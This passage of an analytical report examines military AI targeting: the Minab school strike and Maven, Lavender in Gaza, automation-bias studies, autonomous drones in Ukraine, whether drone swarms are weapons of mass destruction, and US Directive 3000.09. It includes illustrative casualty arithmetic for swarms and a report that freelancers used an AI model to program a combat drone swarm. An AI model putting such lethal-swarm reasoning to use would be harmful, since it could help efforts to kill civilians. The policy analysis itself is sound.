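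Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying its deficiencies, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. But after the strike it added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The addition suggests that the check some officers had expected was feasible, though it doesn't prove that the old version malfunctioned.

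Other insiders doubt that software caused the strike. In a Semafor report summarised in Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026), former military officials blamed human error, and officials familiar with the inquiry told reporters much the same, according to Samaa TV. Rebecca Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) also holds the Pentagon responsible. It compares Minab with American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. Both came before the military used AI at this scale to choose targets.

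Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argues that it amplifies existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgements. That is plausible, and compatible with Crootof's view. A database error that has done no harm can become lethal when a campaign needs a thousand targets in a day. But slower work might not have saved the school, because staff had reviewed the building several times before the war, presumably without this pressure, and left the entry unchanged.

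### Why Minab was not an autonomous attack

A Tomahawk used against a building flies to coordinates that people have given it, rather than searching an area for something that matches a target profile. According to every published account, Central Command determined the specific target. The attack therefore falls outside the UN's September 2026 characterization of autonomous weapons. Even if Maven had proposed the school, a person's approval would put the attack at level 3 of Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale.

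The case is harder if human approval is only a formality. If officers passed a software-generated list straight to the missile crews, one could argue that Maven and the missiles were "operating together" as a single system that selected its own targets. No evidence shows this happened at Minab. But the characterization sets no minimum standard of review, so it is unclear how little a person can do and still have "determined" the target.

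Minab matters to the debate on human control because the attackers had plenty of mechanical control over their weapons but lacked a correct understanding of the target. They chose the place and the time, and recent versions of the Tomahawk can even take new instructions in flight. Limits on a weapon's search area or flight time, which the experts in Geneva discussed at length, would not have helped, because the missiles went where people sent them. The attack would fall outside an agreement confined to autonomous weapons. It was already subject to the general duty to verify targets, which the attackers apparently failed to carry out.

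The case also suggests that using less software does not necessarily give people more control. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public sources such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm "so they don't get them". He considers having someone check the results afterwards more important than whether a human or a machine made the decision.

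### Lavender and twenty seconds of review

The question at Minab is whether people checked one building, but Israeli intelligence officers have described quick checks as routine in Gaza. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site *Local Call* published interviews with six of them about Lavender, a system that rated residents of Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. They said an officer might spend 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

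If these figures held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. One officer spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names would need about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days, to review them all. At an hour per name, the review would take one officer about 18 years.

This is an illustration, not an estimate of deaths. The army did not attack everyone on the list, and the error rate reportedly came from a manual check of several hundred names. The rate also measured only whether a person belonged to a militant group by the army's own criteria, so it leaves out relatives and neighbours killed in the strikes.

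The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. This contradicts the officers' account of what the software did. The army responded to their account of review times mostly by describing its rules, not what analysts did in practice. The six officers' similar accounts are significant evidence, but the officers were anonymous, and no outside investigator has examined the system or its records.

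Lavender, as the officers described it, would still be a decision-support system. But a 20-second check can do very little about a 10 per cent error rate. An officer who approves every name is right nine times out of ten and gets little feedback about the mistakes. The check is useful only if it catches those mistakes, and confirming that the target is a man will miss nearly all of them.

### Experiments on deferring to machines

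Psychologists call the tendency to defer to a machine's advice "automation bias". It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The allegation about Maven concerns the second mistake, while the best recent experiments on military decisions mostly test whether people follow bad advice.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran two of these experiments for *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), with more than 500 participants in total. Each participant saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to classify it and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change the answer. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed themselves most of the time, and about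 two-thirds of the time in the larger experiment. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, used a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Those with the least knowledge of AI tended to distrust the algorithm. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. This suggests that training can help, but that a short introduction could lead people to rely on AI too much.

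Neither study tested officers in a working headquarters. Participants had no professional training and no other intelligence to consult, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. Professionals might resist bad advice better. But real systems, unlike Holbrook's robot, are usually right, so their users have good reason to trust them and less practice at spotting errors. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind a target. The experiments make it hard to believe that a person's approval is a reliable safeguard in those conditions.

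People also make fatal mistakes when they are not deferring to a machine. When the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, the ship's computers had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. People have sometimes been right to overrule a machine, as in some nuclear false alarms.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

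In Ukraine, the main reason to remove the operator from an attack is jamming. A small attack drone usually depends on a radio link, which jamming often cuts in the last few hundred metres. With "terminal guidance", the pilot selects a vehicle on the screen, the software locks on to it, and the drone completes the attack even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Washington think tank CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation of this kind raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent.

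These drones complete attacks without an operator, but most are probably not autonomous weapons in the UN sense, because a person has picked the specific vehicle. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drone firms were still leaving the final decision to strike to a person in March 2026.

The evidence that drones also choose their targets is weaker. The clearest case is the 2024 attack near Bakhmut, but the published description of how the drones chose their targets comes from a drone maker with a commercial interest in impressive results. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could use AI to search for and select targets. The agency's specialists had found a powerful computer on board captured drones. Such hardware makes the claim credible, but it doesn't show whether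 software or a pilot chose the target in a particular attack. Both sides have probably used weapons that meet the UN definition, but it is much less certain how often those weapons have selected and killed people on their own.

An older case from Libya has the same problem. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that forces allied with the Libyan government had "hunted down" retreating opponents the year before with drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish loitering munition. It added that the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the Kargu-2 had operated autonomously or killed anyone while doing so, though some newspapers treated the report as evidence of the first autonomous killing. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator must choose the target and approve the attack, although its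 earlier advertising had promoted autonomous operation.

Under the Chair's reading of the 2026 characterization, the Kargu-2 is an autonomous weapon if it can select and attack people by itself, even if an operator controlled every attack in Libya. Only records from the weapon or testimony from its users could show whether it selected the people it attacked there.

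## Whether drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction

A Kargu-2 drone carries little more than a kilogram of explosive, so one can kill only a few people. Some scholars argue that thousands of such drones acting together would be a weapon of mass destruction. If they are right, the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are an obvious model for controlling at least some autonomous weapons.

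### The definition of 1948

The UN's definition comes from a resolution of a commission that dealt with conventional arms and had to settle which weapons fell outside its remit. The published record, *Commission for Conventional Armaments* (1948), dates the resolution to 12 August 1948. Some later studies give 1946, perhaps because the General Assembly's first resolution, passed that January, called for the elimination of weapons "adaptable to mass destruction", though it did not define them.

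The 1948 definition, restated in the UN General Assembly's *Prohibition of the development and manufacture of new types of weapons* (1977), covers atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with characteristics "comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the other weapons listed. The General Assembly reaffirmed this definition in December 1977 by 102 votes to 1, with 28 abstentions. The same resolution urged states not to develop new weapons of mass destruction based on new scientific principles. That appeal would not apply to a swarm carrying ordinary explosives, which uses no new principle, but the definition does not require a weapon to use one.

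The UN text defines weapons of mass destruction both by type and by effect. The definition by type is a list, which could include a swarm only if its drones carried something like nerve gas. The definition by effect covers anything destructive enough. TIME's *Apocalypse, Up-to-Date* reports that Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser to the same commission, proposed defining them purely by effect, as any invention that could do as much harm as an epidemic, a famine or a natural disaster.

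*Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a study for a US Air Force research centre, reports that Seth Carus, a scholar of weapons of mass destruction, counted 20 definitions of the term in use within the US government. The definition in American criminal law includes bombs and grenades, and prosecutors used it against the surviving Boston Marathon bomber, whose weapons were pressure cookers packed with explosive. Under that definition, even one drone carrying a grenade could qualify.

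The UN definition is much narrower, but it sets no minimum number of deaths. Because of the word "or", a new weapon has to match only one item on the list, and the listed weapons differ greatly in how many people they have killed. The atomic bombs of 1945 each killed tens of thousands, while Iraq's gas attack on the town of Halabja in 1988 killed up to 5,000. Kallenborn objects that an assassin once used the poison ricin to kill one man, so by this standard a handgun would be a weapon of mass destruction. That reading is uncharitable, since the definition is about what weapons can do, and a handgun cannot do what nerve gas did at Halabja. Still, a swarm could meet the definition while being far less destructive than a nuclear bomb.

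### Russell's argument from numbers

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the best-known case that autonomous weapons could qualify as weapons of mass destruction. In *Robots in war*, Russell (2016) calls a weapon scalable if one can increase its impact just by having more of it. A million Kalashnikov rifles can kill a great many people, but only if a million soldiers carry them, and those soldiers need the support of something like a whole state. A million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to buy and program them. He concludes that they would form a new class of weapons of mass destruction and would shift power from states towards terrorists and criminals, as biological weapons might.

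In 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, turned the argument into a short film, "Slaughterbots", which Russell showed at a CCW meeting. In it, tiny drones with small explosive charges use facial recognition to find and kill activists and politicians. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, a fictional manufacturer in the film says that $25 million of drones can wipe out half a city. At $500 each, roughly the price of a small attack drone in Ukraine, that sum would buy 50,000 drones. Even if each killed one person, which is very optimistic for the attacker, they could wipe out only half of a city of 100,000 people. The film's claim therefore holds only for a small city or with much cheaper drones.

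Russell is right that autonomous weapons need fewer operators. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones hidden in trucks and, according to President Zelensky, a corresponding number of operators. Software that chose the targets could have replaced most of them. Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm* suggests that the programming no longer takes a large team either, although writing the software doesn't show that a swarm works in battle.

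But the operators were only part of the Ukrainian effort. Preparations took about a year and a half, and people had to build the drones, smuggle them into Russia and park the trucks near the bases. A million drones would need a lot of storage, charging and transport. Russell's "few people" could probably write the code and give the order, but they could not do the rest without being noticed.

### Kallenborn's test

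Zachary Kallenborn, an American security analyst, examined Russell's claim and reached a narrower conclusion. He concluded that armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction, but that swarms as a class are not.

He first distinguishes a swarm from drones that merely fly at the same time. In a swarm, the drones exchange information and change their behaviour in response. If one drone finds an air-defence gun, the others can avoid it, and if several crash, the rest can take over their tasks. Drones that follow preset routes, or that people steer separately, are "drones en masse". He calls a swarm "fully autonomous" if it both chooses its targets and moves by itself.

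Since existing definitions differ, Kallenborn asks why governments treat weapons of mass destruction separately. He finds three reasons: these weapons cause far more harm than others, they tend to kill civilians indiscriminately, and they work by unusual means such as disease, poison or radiation.

Kallenborn (2020), in *In Defense of 'WMD'*, argues that a swarm can pass any threshold for harm, because its owner can always add drones or give them bigger bombs. As a rough minimum, he suggests 1,000 drones, each with as much explosive as an M67 hand grenade. He admits that the figure is arbitrary, and it is also surprisingly low. An M67 holds about 184 grams of explosive, so the whole swarm would carry 184 kilograms, about as much as two 500-pound aircraft bombs. The swarm would be more dangerous than the two bombs because each drone could attack a different person.

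Whether a drone swarm kills indiscriminately depends on how autonomous it is. If people choose the targets, Kallenborn sees no moral difference between a swarm and any other long-range weapon. An autonomous swarm has to tell a rifle from a rake by itself, perhaps through smoke, and then judge whether a man with a rifle is a soldier or a farmer. Mistakes are more dangerous when the weapon can move. A gun turret that picks its own targets threatens almost nobody if it is fixed in place on the Antarctic ice, but a turret on wheels might wander into a research station. In a swarm, a drone that mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one can pass the mistake on to all the others.

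Swarms fail the last of Kallenborn's three tests. An explosion kills the same way whether a drone or a howitzer delivers the charge, and it leaves no fallout or infection. Kallenborn bases his classification on the other two. Passing all three can hardly be essential, since the UN's list includes radiological weapons, which by his own account do not easily cause mass casualties.

He then considers how well swarms would serve the purposes for which states have wanted weapons of mass destruction. They would be effective at killing large numbers of unprotected people, including infantry in the open and civilians in crowds. They would be poor at assassination, because their noise would warn the victim and they would leave wreckage for investigators. They could keep an enemy out of an area only until their batteries ran down.

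Drone swarms would also be poor strategic deterrents. A deterrent works if the enemy believes that an attack will bring certain and terrible retaliation. Nuclear missiles do immense damage within minutes, and almost nothing can stop a large salvo. But an enemy that hoped to jam, shoot down or hack a swarm might risk attacking. The owner could demonstrate the swarm to try to dispel this hope, but that would help the enemy design countermeasures.

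Kallenborn was not sure in 2020 that anyone would build such a weapon. A swarm that strayed across a border could bring another country into a war, and officers may not trust a weapon they cannot recall. But operators cannot keep track of tens of thousands of drones, and a swarm that needs no operators has no radio link to jam. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

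### How many people a swarm could kill

Multiplying the number of drones launched by the share that get through, and then by the share of those that kill someone, gives an estimate of expected deaths. The figures in the table are all illustrative and are based on the assumption that no drone kills more than one person.

| Drones launched | Share that get through | Share of those that kill | Deaths |
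|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 250 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 50% | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 50% | 500 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 10% | 500 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 80% | 7,200 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 50% | 25,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 50% | 50,000 |

Kallenborn puts the deaths at Nagasaki between 39,000 and 80,000, and his figures for Hiroshima add up to between 90,000 and 146,000. If half the drones got through and half of those each killed one person, an attacker would need 156,000 drones to match the lowest figure for Nagasaki and 360,000 to match the lowest for Hiroshima. If defenders stopped nine in ten, the numbers would rise to 780,000 and 1.8 million. In 1945 a single bomb from one aircraft caused the deaths in each city, and most of today's warheads are more powerful.

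Chemical weapons are an easier standard to meet. On the middling assumptions, 20,000 drones would kill 5,000 people, which matches the highest estimates of the death toll at Halabja. A swarm of that size could therefore reasonably be called "comparable in destructive effect" to a weapon on the UN's list. The case is weaker for Kallenborn's minimum of 1,000 drones, which would kill 250 people.

Of the three factors, only the number of drones has no limit in principle, because the two shares cannot exceed 100 per cent. This is the core of Russell's argument. Money is not much of an obstacle for a state, since 360,000 drones at $500 each would cost $180 million. Ukraine reported making about two million drones in 2024. The difficulty is launching all 360,000 at one city before the inhabitants take shelter.

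The factors also affect one another. Suppose a city's guns and interceptors can destroy 2,000 drones in a night. If the attacker sends 3,000, a third get through, but if the attacker sends 10,000, four-fifths do. Sending more drones therefore also raises the share that get through. Larger numbers may not help against jamming, because a signal that confuses one drone may confuse every drone of the same design. A flaw in the shared software could likewise stop 10,000 drones as easily as ten.

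Assuming one death per drone can overstate the death toll, because several drones may chase the same person. It can also understate the toll, because a large drone with 50 kilograms of explosive can bring down part of an apartment block and kill dozens. Bigger drones cost more and are easier to shoot down, so attackers would have to choose between larger drones and more of them.

### Swarms and barrages in 2026

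Armies already launch drones in the numbers Kallenborn had in mind. On 26 June 2026 Russia said it had intercepted 660 Ukrainian drones overnight, according to Associated Press' *Ukraine unleashes one of its heaviest drone bombardments of Russia* (2026). By 16 November the nightly figure had doubled to 1,336, according to ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026). Twelve days later Russia reported another 1,246, and Russian drones killed at least ten civilians in Ukraine, according to Associated Press' *At least 10 reported killed across Ukraine* (2026).

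The attacks on Russia killed few people for their size. *Ukraine launches record drone barrage on Russia, Moscow says 1,336 drones intercepted* (Bishnu J, 2026) mentions several people injured in the November attack. *Ukraine launches one of its largest aerial attacks of the war* (ABC News, 2026) reports that a barrage of hundreds of drones killed at least six people in August. If "hundreds" meant 600, one person died for every 100 drones. At that rate, 10,000 drones would kill 100 people, and matching the lowest estimate of deaths at Nagasaki would take 3.9 million.

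This comparison probably understates the danger, because Ukraine was not trying to kill as many people as possible. Long-range drones mostly attack sites such as refineries and bridges, and none of these reports describes a weapon that searches for people. The interception figures also do not show how well defences work, because they come from the Russian authorities, who have reason to exaggerate, and they leave out the drones that got through.

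These barrages are not known to be swarms either. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates does not need to communicate with the others. True swarms are much smaller, according to *Рои автономных дронов с ИИ способны в ближайшее время стать массовым оружием* (Karpenko, 2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Times. At least six European companies have tested systems that let one person control 18 drones. American contractors have demonstrated autonomous networks of more than 100, and the Pentagon is working on a "swarm of swarms" with up to 500. The US military had already flown a swarm of 103 small unarmed drones in 2016, so the size of publicized swarms has grown slowly for a decade, though controlling armed drones in combat is harder.

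One of the newer systems still depends heavily on a person. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg report, describes a test by the company Auterion on a farm in Maryland. Five small drones took off in formation. An operator marked five points on a tank seen through the lead drone's camera and pressed a button. The drones then flew the last 200 metres by themselves and hit the tank with chalk-filled dummy bombs. Because a person had picked the tank, this was a swarm with terminal guidance and probably not an autonomous weapon in the UN sense.

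The head of the German company Autonomous Teaming expects formations of thousands of drones next, and told The Times that 10,000 fully autonomous drones would be a completely new kind of combat capability. His company stands to gain from such predictions, but an official at Zitis, a German security-technology agency, doubted that existing air defences could cope with an attack on that scale.

### Nets, jamming and guns

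The variety of defences against drone swarms is a good reason to doubt that swarms resemble nuclear missiles, which can't be stopped by something as simple as a net. Kallenborn lists machine guns, lasers, microwaves, nets, jamming, false data and other swarms, and cites a count of 537 anti-drone systems on the market.

Each defence has gaps. Nets now hang over many roads near the front in Ukraine, but they do not stop drones that travel on the ground, and a city cannot cover every street. Jamming stops a drone that needs a radio link, but not one that recognises its target on its own. The CSIS figures on autonomous navigation in Ukraine show how much this can matter. Of 10,000 attempted attacks, 1,500 would succeed at a rate of 15 per cent and 7,500 at 75 per cent. Those figures come from short-range attacks on targets that pilots had chosen, so they are weak evidence of how a swarm would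 perform when searching a city.

Ships are better defended than most cities, but even they are vulnerable. In a model that Kallenborn cites, eight drones attacked an American destroyer and about four hit it. Jamming equipment that was already available reduced the number of hits considerably.

A weapon can count as a weapon of mass destruction even if defences against it exist. Gas masks and protective suits can save soldiers from many chemical attacks, but nobody considers nerve gas a conventional weapon. Chemical weapons remain terrible because most civilians don't have gas masks, and most don't have anti-drone guns either. Defences against drones do undermine the comparison with nuclear weapons, against which there is hardly any protection.

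### Ordinary explosives and indiscriminate killing

A different objection is that conventional weapons have long been able to kill thousands. American bombers burned much of Tokyo on the night of 9–10 March 1945 and probably killed more people than the atomic bomb did at Nagasaki, but historians do not usually call incendiary bombs weapons of mass destruction. If a high death toll were enough to qualify, the category would include large air forces and the airliners that terrorists hijacked on 11 September 2001.

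Russell's answer concerns the number of people needed to carry out an attack. The Tokyo raid took about 280 bombers with some 3,000 airmen aboard, while a handful of people might order an autonomous attack. This difference is important and explains why people fear swarms in the hands of small groups. But the UN definition refers to destructive effect, not the number of attackers, so anyone who relies on Russell's answer is proposing a new reason to treat swarms specially.

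Kallenborn argues that autonomous swarms, unlike conventional bombs, cannot be used with discrimination. Part of his evidence, writing in 2020, was a roboticist's 2012 prediction that machines might achieve limited discrimination "within the next 50 years". Machine vision has improved much faster than that, so the claim that swarms are inherently indiscriminate now looks too strong. Some advocates of autonomy expect it to reduce civilian deaths. Better vision would still not solve everything, because it is harder to recognise that a wounded man has stopped fighting than to recognise a rifle.

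A swarm's ability to distinguish military targets from civilians also depends on the setting. Kallenborn concedes that warships on the open sea are easier to distinguish than fighters in a town. A swarm that attacks only warships far from shipping lanes might kill thousands of sailors and no civilians. One autonomous drone in a market may be just as unable to recognise a civilian as 10,000 drones. Adding drones multiplies the consequences of this inability, which comes from the software and the setting.

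In *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, the lawyer Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez goes further than Kallenborn. She argues that no operator could meaningfully control thousands of drones, so any large swarm would be indiscriminate and disproportionate. One faulty drone might mistake a school bus for a target and lead the others to attack more school buses. This danger is real, but it does not make every large swarm unlawful, because limits on target type, place and time can restrict a weapon even if nobody supervises each drone.

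She also cites Judge Shahabuddeen's dissenting opinion in the International Court of Justice's 1996 case on nuclear weapons, which emphasised their ability to "kill millions" in a single use. This supports her argument less than she suggests, because an attacker would need four million drones to kill one million people if half the drones got through and half of those each killed one person.

### Precise mass killing

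The worst use of a swarm might be to kill selectively. The manufacturer in "Slaughterbots" promises to kill half a city, "the bad half". Kallenborn warns that some governments might want swarms for genocide, because ethnic markers are often visible and software might detect them. Russell adds that autonomous weapons suit repression because victims cannot bribe them or plead with them for mercy.

In Rwanda in 1994, militias, soldiers and civilians killed at least half a million people, mainly Tutsi, with machetes and guns. The organisers needed a great many participants, and some of those they called on refused or hid their neighbours. With enough drones and a list of faces, a government could carry out such killings without most of those participants. Unlike a nuclear bomb, the drones would also leave houses, factories and roads intact, and they could spare the government's supporters living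 next door to the victims.

Leaders have been reluctant to use nuclear weapons partly because the destruction is so vast and hard to contain. A swarm that kills only chosen people might seem far more usable, so nuclear weapons are a poor comparison for the danger it poses. Better target recognition would increase that danger, although under Kallenborn's test it would weaken the case for calling the swarm a weapon of mass destruction.

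His proposed "swarm score" has the same weakness. It would rate a swarm by its number of armed drones and the power of their munitions. A thousand drones built to destroy tanks would score higher than a thousand with small charges and facial recognition, even though the second swarm is a greater threat to civilians. A prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people, such as the one the ICRC has proposed, would address that danger more directly.

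### What the label would change

Two treaties restrict where states can place weapons of mass destruction, but neither defines the term. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put such weapons into orbit, on the Moon or elsewhere in space. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids them on the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone of 12 nautical miles. If autonomous swarms counted as weapons of mass destruction, both prohibitions would apply to them, so a navy could not leave pods of attack drones dormant on the bed of the open ocean. The Modern War Institute article notes that this could reduce the threat that swarms pose to submarines carrying nuclear missiles.

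The treaties would not stop anyone from making, owning or selling a swarm, or from launching one from a truck. A state that badly wanted drones on the seabed might also withdraw from the seabed treaty, which would free it to put nuclear weapons there. Kallenborn thinks states might accept limits on swarms to avoid that outcome.

Classifying drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction would not change the major treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, because each applies only to its own kind of weapon. It would also leave Resolution 1540 unchanged, in which the UN Security Council required states to keep those three kinds of weapons from terrorists. The Council would have to adopt new wording to include swarms. No international body has the task of adding weapons to the category. The parties to the space and seabed treaties would have to agree that the term includes swarms, and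 countries developing swarms could refuse.

Viveros Álvarez accepts that labelling drone swarms weapons of mass destruction would not by itself immediately restrict them. She hopes the stigma would discourage governments from using them and help to bring about a treaty. Kallenborn expects the label to affect how the world responds to an attack. He cites a 2012 poll in which 17 per cent of Americans supported military involvement in Syria, rising to 63 per cent if the Syrian government used chemical weapons against its people. But the pollsters asked about chemical weapons by name, so the result reflects Americans' horror at gas and doesn't show that they would feel the same about drones if those were reclassified.

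Calling drone swarms weapons of mass destruction could also give governments a way to delay the talks in Geneva. The commission of 1948 defined the term to separate such weapons from the conventional arms it was responsible for, and the CCW deals with conventional weapons. A government that wanted to delay the talks could therefore argue that swarms no longer belonged there. Kallenborn notes a problem with thresholds: if a treaty restricted swarms of more than 1,000 drones, an adversary might build one with 999. Inspectors would also have to establish whether a swarm was fully autonomous, which depends largely on its software.

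Kallenborn has since suggested a more flexible scheme in Brookings' *Applying arms-control frameworks to autonomous weapons*. He would sort autonomous weapons into tiers by their likelihood of error and risk to civilians, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules with different restrictions. Guns that defend ships against missiles would be in the lowest tier, offensive weapons that use machine learning to target people in a higher one, and autonomous nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological weapons in the top tier, which would be banned. States could adopt these tiers without agreeing on what counts as mass destruction, and the rules could cover an attack on a crowd by ten drones as well as one by ten thousand.

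## The US directive and the case for treating autonomous weapons as ordinary arms

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, sorts autonomous weapons by risk, more simply than Kallenborn's tiers do. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, though many people take the directive for a ban. The policy also does not require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in it. The directive does require some weapons to pass an extra review before the military may develop or use them.

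### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) distinguishes autonomous weapons from "semi-autonomous" ones, which are meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as one model of tank. The Chair in Geneva made almost the same distinction in 2026.

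The UN characterization depends on what a weapon can do, while the American exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use them. A drone whose software could choose its own targets may therefore not need senior review if the Pentagon intends to use it only against targets that an operator has picked. Commanders must get approval before they let the drone choose targets itself.

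The directive also exempts some supervised defensive weapons, as long as they fire at equipment and not people. The table shows how the rules apply to several examples.

| Weapon | Senior approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx defending a crewed ship against missiles | Not needed | Supervised defence against objects |
| Drone that finishes an attack on a tank its pilot selected | Not needed | Semi-autonomous |
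| Autonomous drone that only jams enemy radios | Not needed | Non-lethal, with no physical force |
| Loitering munition that looks for any enemy radar | Needed | The operator selects only a class of target |
| Supervised gun that defends a base by shooting at people | Needed | The defensive exemption covers only equipment |
| Sea mine | Directive does not apply | Mines are outside its scope |

### Two rounds of signatures

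Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before the weapon enters operational use, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve it.

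In the first round, the officials check that the design lets commanders exercise judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must also be designed to finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intends or, if it cannot, to break off or get an operator's input. Lawyers complete a preliminary review, and the developers must have a plan for testing.

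By the second round, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to interfere with it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unexpected behaviour. Operators must have training, an interface they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A full legal review must also be complete.

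The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It sets no maximum error rate, so the acceptable rate depends largely on what officials are willing to accept.

The US directive requires new approval for a weapon if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially. The experts in Geneva deleted a similar review requirement from their text, along with traceability and explainability, which some states had called unclear. But the directive has required technologies to be "auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel" since 2023, so at least one large military found the terms clear enough to use in its own rules.

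### Waivers and secrecy

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive neither defines urgency nor limits how long a waiver lasts. Congress has since added a check, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees of a waiver, describe the weapon, and give the reason and expected duration. It has 30 days after issuing the waiver to do so, and the military may already have used the weapon by then.

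Nobody outside the government can say how strict the review is in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense (2023) inferred that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the Pentagon had waived the review for those that did. When DefenseScoop (2023) later asked about individual weapons, officials declined to discuss them. A separate law now requires an annual report to Congress, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The report helps legislators more than foreign governments, which have little to rely on except the Pentagon's own statements.

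### The rewrite ordered in 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and called for a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest known.

The memorandum does not make clear whether the rules will loosen. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, which it defines as people being able to monitor and correct a system. Senator Ruben Gallego, worried about the haste, asked the Pentagon in a June letter how it would stop adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops (Gallego, 2026).

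Others want the directive to cover more. It excludes systems that are not weapons, which probably leaves out decision-support systems such as Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. On that view, some targeting software would need the same tests as a loitering munition. Those tests would not have corrected the Pentagon's old entry for the school in Minab, but testers might have asked how the software handled outdated data.

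The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the review into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's June 2026 draft would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon record how it selected targets. A statute would be harder for a defence secretary to change than a directive. The draft also directs the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it gives much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds.

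### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The US directive requires designers to build weapons so that users can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A US paper submitted to the CCW in August 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term, because no fixed level of judgement suits every weapon and situation.

The Congressional Research Service explains that this judgement means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control of it. A commander can exercise it before launch by studying the area, choosing the type of target and setting a time limit. The munition may then attack a radar the commander has never seen.

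This makes sense for some weapons. Someone who fires an unguided rocket by hand controls the launch completely but may miss the target by a hundred metres, while a homing missile that corrects its own course is more likely to hit what its user intends. But "appropriate" sets no minimum level of human judgement. The directive would allow the day-long search for enemy fighters over 500 square kilometres if three officials and the commander considered judgement before launch sufficient.

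### Why some governments see ordinary arms

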